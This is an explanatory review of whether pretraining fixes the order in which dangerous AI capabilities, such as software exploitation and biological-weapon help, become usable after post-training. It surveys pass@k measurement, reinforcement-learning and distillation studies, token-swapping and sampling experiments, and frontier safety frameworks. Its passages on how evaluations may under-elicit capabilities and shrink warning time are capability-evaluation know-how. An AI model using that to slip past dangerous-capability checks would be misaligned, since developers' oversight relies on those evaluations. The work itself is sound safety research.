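# Whether pretraining fixes the order in which dangerous AI capabilities can be unlocked

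## What it would mean for pretraining to fix the order

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code, which produces a base model. Post-training is all later training, which turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools. Some abilities that worry governments and AI companies, such as breaking into computer systems, may become usable only after post-training. Even so, pretraining may already have determined which dangerous capability becomes usable first, which comes next, and how much more pretraining the second one requires. Researchers disagree about whether it has, largely because they disagree about what post-training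 does.

### Pretraining and post-training

A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert's (2026) post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the beginning of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A user had to find the right answer among unrelated text. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

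Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of post-training. The model still predicts the next piece of text, but on examples that developers have picked, such as a question about a president followed by a short correct reply. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks each final result, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. The model needs no example answers to copy. If the problem is to add up the prime numbers below 20, the checker gives 1 point for 77 and 0 for anything else, however the model got there. For code, the checker can run the program against a set of tests. The model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all fail or all pass, because no attempt then scores better than another, so what it can learn through RLVR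 depends on what it can sometimes do already. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

Distillation avoids that limit by training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, the OpenThoughts project released 1.2 million training examples drawn from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. A smaller model trained on them doesn't have to find the solutions itself.

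These methods vary greatly in scale. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining the base model, and Lambert notes that the share of compute going to post-training has grown since. Two experiments on "post-training" may therefore involve very different amounts of it. "Elicitation" is a broader term for any method of bringing out what a model can do, including prompts and tools that leave the model itself unchanged. The word implies that the ability was already there, which is the point in dispute, so it is best read only as a name for the methods.

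### Counting successes over many attempts

A base model that fails a task on its first attempt may succeed on its fortieth, so how capable it looks depends on how many attempts it gets. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is 0.99 to the power 256, or about 0.08, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

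Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the usual way of estimating the figure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They draw n samples, where n ≥ k, count the c that succeed, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible batches of k samples that contain no success. Putting the observed single-attempt success rate into the simpler formula consistently underestimates the figure. Both calculations also assume that every attempt is an independent draw from the same model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. That assumption fails when an agent reads its own error messages and tries again.

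The 92% applies to a single problem, not to a benchmark average. A model that scores 1% overall might have a 1% chance on every problem, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest, in which case more sampling gains nothing. Real models fall in between. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six base models on agent tasks without any post-training. Each model was given a short opening section of another model's work so that it would continue in the right format. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a pass@1 of 7.38% and a pass@8 of 24.20%, and there was no bug that it solved in all eight runs. If every bug had been equally hard for it, its pass@8 would have been about 46%, so its successes must have been concentrated on some of the bugs. MiMo-V2.5-Base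 had a pass@1 of 37.70% and a pass@8 of 59.40%, and it solved 82 bugs in all eight runs.

Comparing pass@k before and after post-training gives a rough test of what the training did. In sharpening, pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k barely moves or falls, which means the model has become reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In expansion, both rise. The test needs a limit on k because a language model gives almost any string some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost anything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore count only what a model can produce within a finite budget, which they call its accessible support. A close equivalent, feasible support, is the set of behaviours that a model produces at least once within a realistic number of samples.

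### Which capabilities count as dangerous

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm, so skill alone does not make a capability dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers similar capabilities and adds harmful manipulation. Two examples are enough for most purposes: finding and exploiting software flaws, and giving a non-expert help with a biological weapon that would otherwise require an expert.

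Companies have already met such thresholds at different times. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recalled that its models were approaching its "High" threshold for biology in June 2025, and announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the more severe "Critical" level for cybersecurity in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This sequence is weak evidence about pretraining because it compares different levels of severity, and because OpenAI could have changed both its base models and its post-training between those dates.

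### Thresholds, gaps and what can happen to them

Stating the question precisely requires two thresholds for each capability. The latent threshold is the amount of pretraining at which a base model first succeeds at a task within some fixed, large number of samples. The elicited threshold is the amount of pretraining a model needs to succeed reliably in one attempt after post-training. Either threshold can come first. A base model may succeed occasionally long before any post-training can make it reliable, while distillation might teach a model something its base version would not have found in thousands of tries.

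*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the idea that training can move such a threshold. Snell and colleagues took checkpoints (copies saved partway through pretraining) of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and compared each checkpoint's accuracy when prompted with a few examples with its accuracy after fine-tuning on the task. On school mathematics problems and a broad test of knowledge, the fine-tuned models began to improve at an earlier point in pretraining, and more fine-tuning data moved that point earlier still. They did not use large numbers of samples, so the threshold they measured before fine-tuning is not quite a latent threshold. Their result does mean that an elicited threshold has no single value, because it depends on the training recipe, just as a latent threshold depends on the number of samples.

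"Amount of pretraining" can mean text processed, computation spent, or how well the model predicts text. Snell and colleagues use the last of these. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the performance of the better post-trained models rises steadily with pretraining computation, but the accuracy of base models often does not when different model families are compared. Thresholds are therefore easier to compare within one family than across several. Even within one training run, the same quantity of text can have a larger or smaller effect. A model that Qin and colleagues trained went from 10.15% to 27.30% on SWE-bench Verified during the stage that introduced records of agents at work and longer documents.

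A capability gap is the distance between the thresholds of two capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model reaches its latent threshold for a cyber task after 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and for a biology task after 10 trillion. The latent gap is 6 trillion tokens, with cyber first. Post-training can then do any of four things to this gap.

| Outcome | Elicited cyber threshold (trillion tokens) | Elicited biology threshold (trillion tokens) | Gap |
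|---|---|---|---|
| Order and gap survive | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Gap shrinks (compression) | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Gap grows | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Order reverses | 12 | 11 | 1, with biology first |

Pretraining fixes the order in the strong sense only in the top row. If the gap compresses or grows, pretraining fixes the sequence but not the spacing. A reversal means that post-training has overridden the order from pretraining, which might happen if a developer trained hard on one task and neglected the other.

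This gap is different from the difference in success rates, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the compressed case, a checkpoint after 9 trillion tokens might succeed in 5% of attempts at the cyber task and 0.1% at the biology task before post-training, a difference of about 5 percentage points. After post-training, the rates might be 95% and 40%, a difference of 55 points. The gap in pretraining has halved, while the gap in success rate has grown elevenfold. On a graph of success rate against pretraining, post-training has moved the two curves closer together but also made them steeper, so a checkpoint between them is good at one task and still poor at the other. By 15 trillion tokens, both rates might be close to 100%, and the difference in success would be nearly gone even though neither threshold had moved. Success rates at a single checkpoint therefore can't show whether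 post-training has narrowed or widened the gap in pretraining.

### Why the distance matters

Whether pretraining fixes the order matters in practice because it affects how much warning developers get before a dangerous capability appears. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not. Some protections, such as securing a model against theft by a determined attacker, take a long time to prepare, so developers need advance warning, which they can get by watching for another capability that arrives earlier. Karnofsky left several candidates off the list of tripwires because another candidate looked like a good early sign of them, and Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes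 building such early signs into companies' safety thresholds. If the gaps between capabilities survive post-training, developers who see the first capability have the rest of the gap to prepare for the second. If the gaps shrink, one round of post-training may carry a model past several thresholds at once, and if the order reverses, the capability meant to give warning appears after the one it was meant to predict.

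A gap in pretraining between two capabilities doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time, because one developer may take far longer than another to train on the same trillion tokens. A model can also improve without more pretraining. For the second version of its small OLMoE model, the Allen Institute for AI changed the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone, and the average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. If a base model has already passed the elicited thresholds for two capabilities, both can appear in its next release.

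Developers test for each dangerous capability directly, but a test finds only what the testers manage to elicit. Google acknowledges that others may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than the company puts into assessing it. Its framework therefore sets alert thresholds that are meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level, and includes checks for material changes in capability after post-training runs. The right size for this safety buffer depends on how much capability later training can add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier version of these provisions at 25% on this point because they left the allowance for later post-training largely implicit. The Astra case suggests how short the notice can be. OpenAI published its warning the day after reaching its conclusion, based on evaluations from the preceding few days,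 and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

### Three positions

How much post-training can change a gap depends on what it does to a base model, and there are three positions on this. The first is that post-training only reweights what the base model can already do, so anything a finished model does reliably, its base model did occasionally. Lambert has argued for a version of this, but expects it to hold only where post-training is light. The second is that reinforcement learning can build strategies that the base model rarely or never produces. The third is that the effect varies with the state of the base model, so the same training may sharpen one skill and expand another, depending on how far pretraining had developed each.

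## The case that post-training only reweights what the base model can do

The first position began as a claim about conversational style. Researchers later extended it to reasoning, where they could test it by giving base models hundreds of attempts at the same problem.

### From style to reasoning

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the "superficial alignment hypothesis". They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers judged its answers to 300 prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

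That is impressive for so little training, but a preference between two travel itineraries is weak evidence about difficult skills. Lambert objects that a few thousand examples can improve scores on tests of chat quality without improving harder capabilities, and that reinforcement learning has since taught base models to write out long chains of reasoning and solve more problems. The hypothesis was also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that its supporters had offered quite different kinds of evidence for it (that a few examples are enough, or a few changed parameters, or a good prompt) and that "knowledge" and "capabilities" had no precise definition. The paper proposes a definition that draws on algorithmic information theory.

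Lambert's own "elicitation" account is broader. He compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Teams start most seasons with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more speed during a season than from one chassis to the next. Similarly, he argues, post-training can bring very large gains by amplifying useful behaviour that the base model already has. Benchmark scores alone can't refute this view, since any improvement might have come from hidden potential, so a test also has to measure what the base model could do before the improvement.

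### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues ran that test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, published in April 2025. For mathematics, they compared each base model with a version trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME, a competition for strong secondary school students.

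Yue and colleagues gave each model up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the hardest. Each attempt could be up to 16,384 tokens long, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model favour its more likely tokens. The base model and the RLVR model received the same prompt, with no worked examples, because the base model could have learned from them. Base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless text, but with enough attempts they also produced correct solutions.

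The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models known for strong AIME results. These models began with a lead of nearly 30 points on the 2024 AIME but also lost it as k rose.

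The same pattern appeared in programming and visual reasoning, but those comparisons are weaker evidence about pretraining because the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. The results therefore show how little RLVR added to an earlier round of post-training.

Average scores can hide whether each model solves problems that the other can't, so Yue and colleagues listed the problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model also solved. On Minerva, RLVR increased both the number of problems that the model solved almost every time and the number that it never solved.

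The losses grew as training went on. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores during training on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems, both on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Stage | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
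| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

This is almost pure sharpening. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the unseen ones, and pass@256 on the unseen problems fell by 4.4 points.

The decline is not universal, though. Yue and colleagues ran six reinforcement learning algorithms in the same setting, and three ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the unseen problems. All six did on MATH500, an easier set. These small differences suggest that RLVR adds little to coverage, rather than always reducing it. For all six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 on the unseen problems was also more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. If the base model's pass@256 is the ceiling, RLVR made only part of the available ability reliable.

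Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, as did raising the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. In both cases the base model still scored higher at large k, so loss of variety explains only some of the narrowing.

Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how likely the base model was to write the RLVR model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the base model predicts the text better. On two AIME problems, the RLVR model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the solutions the base model was most likely to write itself. They concluded that RLVR draws on reasoning the base model already has.

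Two problems is a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide unlikely steps. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, for example, the base model might give 40 of the tokens a probability of 5%, where it would have given its own choice 50%. Each of those tokens makes the whole text ten times less likely, so together they make it 10^40 times less likely, yet perplexity rises by less than 10%. The test does show that the RLVR model's solutions are, for most of their length, typical of what the base model would write, but it can't rule out a few decisive steps that the base model would rarely take.

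Yue and colleagues found that distillation was the exception. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed well above the base model along the whole pass@k curve, and they concluded that it had learned reasoning patterns from DeepSeek-R1. So even the leading evidence for the reweighting view applies to reinforcement learning, not to post-training as a whole.

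They attribute the difference to RLVR learning only from the model's own attempts. The number of possible texts is enormous, and a model that strays far from what pretraining taught it will almost always write nonsense, which earns no reward. Pretraining makes the search possible but also keeps it near what the base model already writes. Reinforcement learning did discover new strategies in board games such as Go, but those games have far fewer possible moves, and systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to current RLVR methods, and suggest that better exploration, continued scaling, or agents that interact with an environment over many turns might get past the limit.

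Developers have since adopted the same kind of measurement for their own base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, uses pass@k with many samples on harder problems because base models make formatting errors and their results vary between samples. It adds that two other recent base models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base, can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, though perhaps only infrequently.

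### Are the extra successes lucky guesses?

A checker that looks only at the final answer also gives credit for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts at each. Language models don't guess uniformly, but the calculation shows that a success at very large k may be weak evidence that a model can reason its way to the answer.

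Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning themselves. Among the school word problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the RLVR model. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally get right without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The curves on those 18 followed a similar pattern. The base model had solved seven of them with a success rate below 5%. One was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution, compared with four of six for the RLVR model. Programming problems are a further check because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

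Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, came to a different conclusion using a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They had too many attempts to check by hand, so they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each chain several times. They reported results under lenient, majority and strict rules for combining its verdicts.

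Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version. On ordinary pass@K the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K the RLVR model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on both the 2024 and the 2025 AIME. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which the base model can't have seen because they came out after its pretraining. On two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, the gap was small because the base model soon found sound solutions. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the RLVR training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

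Neither set of checks is decisive. Yue and colleagues read solutions to about a dozen AIME problems, counting both models. Wen and colleagues examined one pair of models and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, though they checked some of its verdicts by hand. The judge had learned from a reasoning model, and their definition of correct reasoning required it to be complete as well as accurate. The judge could therefore have marked down a base model that understood the problem but skipped steps.

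Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share p of the attempts are sound, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β, and the average for sound attempts is higher by (1 − p)(α − β). With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the overall average is 0.27. Sound attempts score 0.63 above it on average and flawed ones 0.07 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the reward depends only on the answer.

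This argument conflicts less with the reweighting view than it may seem. It requires p to be above zero, because if no attempt is sound, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. It therefore describes reweighting from bad reasoning towards good.

Part of the original result still holds despite the dispute. On easier mathematics, RLVR mostly makes a model reliable at problems that the base model can already solve properly. Guessing can't explain the programming results, though those experiments start from fine-tuned models. On hard competition problems, ordinary pass@k probably overstates what the base model can do, and Wen and colleagues' results leave open the possibility that RLVR brought sound solutions within practical reach for the first time.

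### How little of the text changes

Pass@k scores whole attempts, but other researchers have looked at where within an attempt the trained model departs from the base model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with four RLVR versions of them. The base models wrote solutions, and the researchers recorded which token each RLVR version ranked highest at every position. Within each pair, the top-ranked tokens differed at about 1 to 4% of positions. At those positions, the RLVR model's choice was on average about second in the base model's ranking and almost never outside the top five. The differences clustered where the base model's next-token predictions were uncertain.

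They report that inserting the RLVR model's preferred tokens at those positions reproduces that model's score exactly. This part of the result is nearly guaranteed because they used deterministic decoding, in which a model always writes its top choice. Two models that agree at every other position will therefore write the same text once their disagreements are removed.

The best evidence for the reweighting view comes from ReasonMaxxer, a training method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. It takes a few hundred solutions written by the base model, keeps only problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and finds the points where the model was highly uncertain. At those points, it raises the probability of tokens that led to correct answers and lowers that of tokens that led to wrong ones, while keeping the model's predictions elsewhere close to the base model's. Across three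 model families and six mathematics benchmarks, this matched or beat publicly available RLVR models at about a thousandth of the training cost. So a few hundred of the base model's own attempts contained enough information to match those RLVR models. But the result covers only mathematics and public models of at most 32 billion parameters, and much longer training might do something other than reweight.

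In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team swapped tokens between the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two RLVR versions of it. Inserting about 38 tokens per solution from the version trained with SimpleRL, the milder recipe, raised the base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 8% to 25%, matching the RLVR model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into that RLVR model's solutions lowered its score to 8%. The version trained with DAPO, the more aggressive recipe, scored about 44%, and the base model needed about 280 inserted tokens to match it, which was still under 8% of the text.

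In the same experiments, DAPO, the training recipe that improved the model most, also moved it further from the base model's predictions, which is a reason for caution about the reweighting view. Where the trained and base models diverged noticeably, the SimpleRL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time, but for DAPO the figure was only a little over 80%. DAPO also overrode some predictions to which the base model had assigned high probability.

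### Can sampling alone do the same job?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's already likely outputs more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should work just as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling. A language model assigns a probability p to every complete text it might write. Power sampling is designed to draw texts in proportion to p^α, with α = 4 in their experiments, so that likely texts become much more likely and unlikely ones are almost never drawn.

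Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately without regard to what comes later. Suppose a solution can begin in one of two ways. The first has a probability of 40% and only one continuation. The second has a probability of 60%, split among three continuations of 20% each. With α = 2, a low temperature gives the two beginnings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours the second. Power sampling gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and favours the first because it leads to the single most likely solution.

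Computing p^α for every possible text is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of text, then repeatedly picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is under the base model. This uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling but needs no training or answer checker.

The results came close to those of reinforcement learning. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after RLVR. On HumanEval, a programming test outside the RLVR model's training, power sampling scored 57.3% and RLVR 53.7%. Power sampling also kept the base model's success rate at large k. But sampling at a low temperature alone scored 69.0% on MATH500, so most of the gain there came from this simpler kind of sharpening. Karan and Du also limited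 answers to 3,072 tokens, which is short for hard problems.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues evaluated power sampling and token replacement on the same harder test. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR. The test used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and up to 8,192 tokens per attempt. RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

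In token replacement, both models process the text so far at every step. If their top choices differ, the RLVR model's choice becomes the next token; if they agree, the base model samples as usual. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RLVR model, but pass@1 reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the RLVR gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). Unlike in the deterministic version, the base model could still sample a token other than the shared top choice at the remaining positions, so this result was not guaranteed.

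Power sampling did much worse than token replacement. On MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the RLVR gain for three pairs of models, while token replacement recovered at least 86%. On the AIME problems, it did not consistently improve on always taking the base model's most likely token. The sampler may explain some of the failure, since the share of attempts with no final answer rose from 12% to 22% and more attempts ended in repetition.

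Power sampling can also be expected to do poorly on hard problems for a more basic reason. It favors likely answers, while RLVR rewards correct ones, and a model's most likely answer may be wrong. If a correct solution is 40 times less likely than a wrong one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it about 2.5 million times less likely. RLVR would instead make the correct solution more likely once the model happened to find it. The failure of power sampling is therefore evidence against the idea that RLVR simply makes a model's likely answers even more likely, but it leaves open the possibility that RLVR promotes correct solutions the base model rarely writes.

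### Why both sides can cite the same experiment

Supporters of reweighting can point out that the base model wrote 96% of the text in Zhang and colleagues' successful hybrid. The RLVR model also usually began its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its pass@1 to 13.2%, which recovered about 35% of the RLVR gain. One word can't teach a model any mathematics, so that part of the gain must have been elicitation. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RLVR model 61.4%, so the base model again overtook the RLVR model, as Yue and colleagues had described.

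The other side can reply that the base model would not have put any of the borrowed tokens first. When Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, pass@1 reached only 14.7%. The RLVR model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted the word at fixed kinds of places cut pass@1 to 4.5%. In a set of successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Wait" made up a very small share. The RLVR model supplied the choice of continuation at particular points, and no simple rule captured how to make that choice.

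A small share of tokens can still have a large effect, because everything written afterwards depends on them. The hybrid's solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's and contained roughly 250 borrowed tokens each. Whether the base model could have solved the problems alone depends on how many of those tokens were decisive. Suppose, for illustration, that it would choose each decisive token correctly 30% of the time. If there were five, it would get them all right in 0.24% of attempts, and would have a 46% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. If there were ten, the chance over 256 attempts would fall to about 0.15%. In both cases RLVR would have changed only a few tokens, each of them plausible to the base model, but in the second it would have produced a solution that the base model almost never reaches.

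Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that RLVR creates reasoning the base model could not produce, because their hybrid is neither the base model nor the RLVR model, and a limited number of attempts can't reveal everything a model might write. The hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, clearly more than the RLVR model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

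Reweighting could even produce what looks like a new ability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a shift in how often a model chooses each reasoning strategy, and proves that such a shift can expand or contract the set of problems the model solves within a fixed number of attempts. If a base model uses the right strategy once in 100,000 attempts, 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training raises the rate to one in ten, the strategy will almost certainly appear within 256 attempts, even though training has only changed its probability.

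## The case that reinforcement learning builds strategies the base model rarely produces

According to the second position, reinforcement learning can make a strategy routine even if the base model almost never uses it. A complete solution does not have to appear by luck first, because training can strengthen small steps and then join them together. This is hard to test on commercial language models because nobody can check everything in their pretraining data, and a solution that looks new may have been in that data. Supporters therefore rely mainly on small experiments in which researchers wrote the data or invented the task.

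### Shortcuts in an invented grammar

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar. The grammar has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one to three longer strings. Every string belongs to only one letter, so the model can also contract a string back into its letter. The pretraining text consisted of chains of random expansions and contractions in which every step applied only one rule.

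In the reinforcement learning stage, the model received a long word and had to contract it to the single letter it came from, using at most 256 tokens. It earned a reward if its steps followed on from one another in the right format and ended at the right letter, even if some steps broke the grammar's rules. The problems had five levels of difficulty, and training used only the first three. At level 1, the shortest rule-by-rule solution fit within the limit. At level 2 it was one step too long, at level 3 two steps too long, and so on.

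The harder problems therefore call for shortcuts. If the rules let the model contract "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", a macro contraction goes directly from "bae" to "a", skipping the intermediate "bc". A parallel contraction applies two unrelated rules in a single step. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so a program could classify each step as an ordinary contraction, a valid shortcut or an invalid one.

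With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5, the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at both of those levels within 16 attempts. For practical purposes, training expanded what the model could solve, but the result doesn't prove that the base model had no chance, since zero successes in about 33,000 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of one in 20,000. The 256-token limit also matters because, with more tokens, the base model could in principle have contracted the same words one rule at a time. Training therefore gave it a shorter procedure for problems it already had the rules to solve.

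The individual steps are better evidence of what happened during training. Early successes consisted mostly of ordinary contractions, which the model was getting better at. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered ordinary ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later. The model found new macros fastest at around iteration 10,000, and by the end it mostly reused macros from earlier checkpoints. The model first improved at single steps, then joined them, and then reused the joined steps on problems it had not solved before, which is hard to describe as the amplification of finished solutions.

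### Why copying successes stops working

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates attempts, discards the failures and learns to predict the text of the successes. Both methods used the same problems and the same reward, with four attempts at each problem. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but soon levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving it and had its largest advantage on the hardest problems. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning fell behind even though it tried plenty of shortcuts, most of which were invalid.

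A successful attempt can contain an invalid step, because the reward depends on the final letter. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to copy that step along with the useful ones. The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also learns from the failures. Suppose that n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and that some kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, GRPO changes the probability of that step in proportion to

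√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures. The step's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat the step because it appears in a successful attempt. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would initially push the model in the same direction. They diverge in practice because training repeatedly updates the model on small batches.

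ReasonMaxxer also learns from wrong answers, which helps to explain how it could match RLVR models without reinforcement learning.

### What the model needed from pretraining

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the weight given to contractions whenever the program that wrote the pretraining data could choose between expansions and contractions. With three possible expansions and one contraction, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a probability of 1/4, and a weight of 4 gives it a probability of 4/7. Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed shortcuts during reinforcement learning, and higher weights led to more shortcuts, sooner.

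A higher weight makes contractions both more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers pretrained another model on data with about the same share of contractions as the weight-2 data but fewer in a row. It developed few shortcuts and behaved much like the model pretrained with a weight of 1. So knowing the individual rules was not enough for reinforcement learning to compress sequences of them. The model also had to have seen rules applied in sequence during pretraining.

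### The same test in a larger model

Letters in the grammar always mean the same thing, so the small model might have just memorized a list of useful strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR. The model had to simplify each circuit within 128 tokens. The researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens and chose new variable names for every problem. They fine-tuned the model on examples that removed one gate at a time, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

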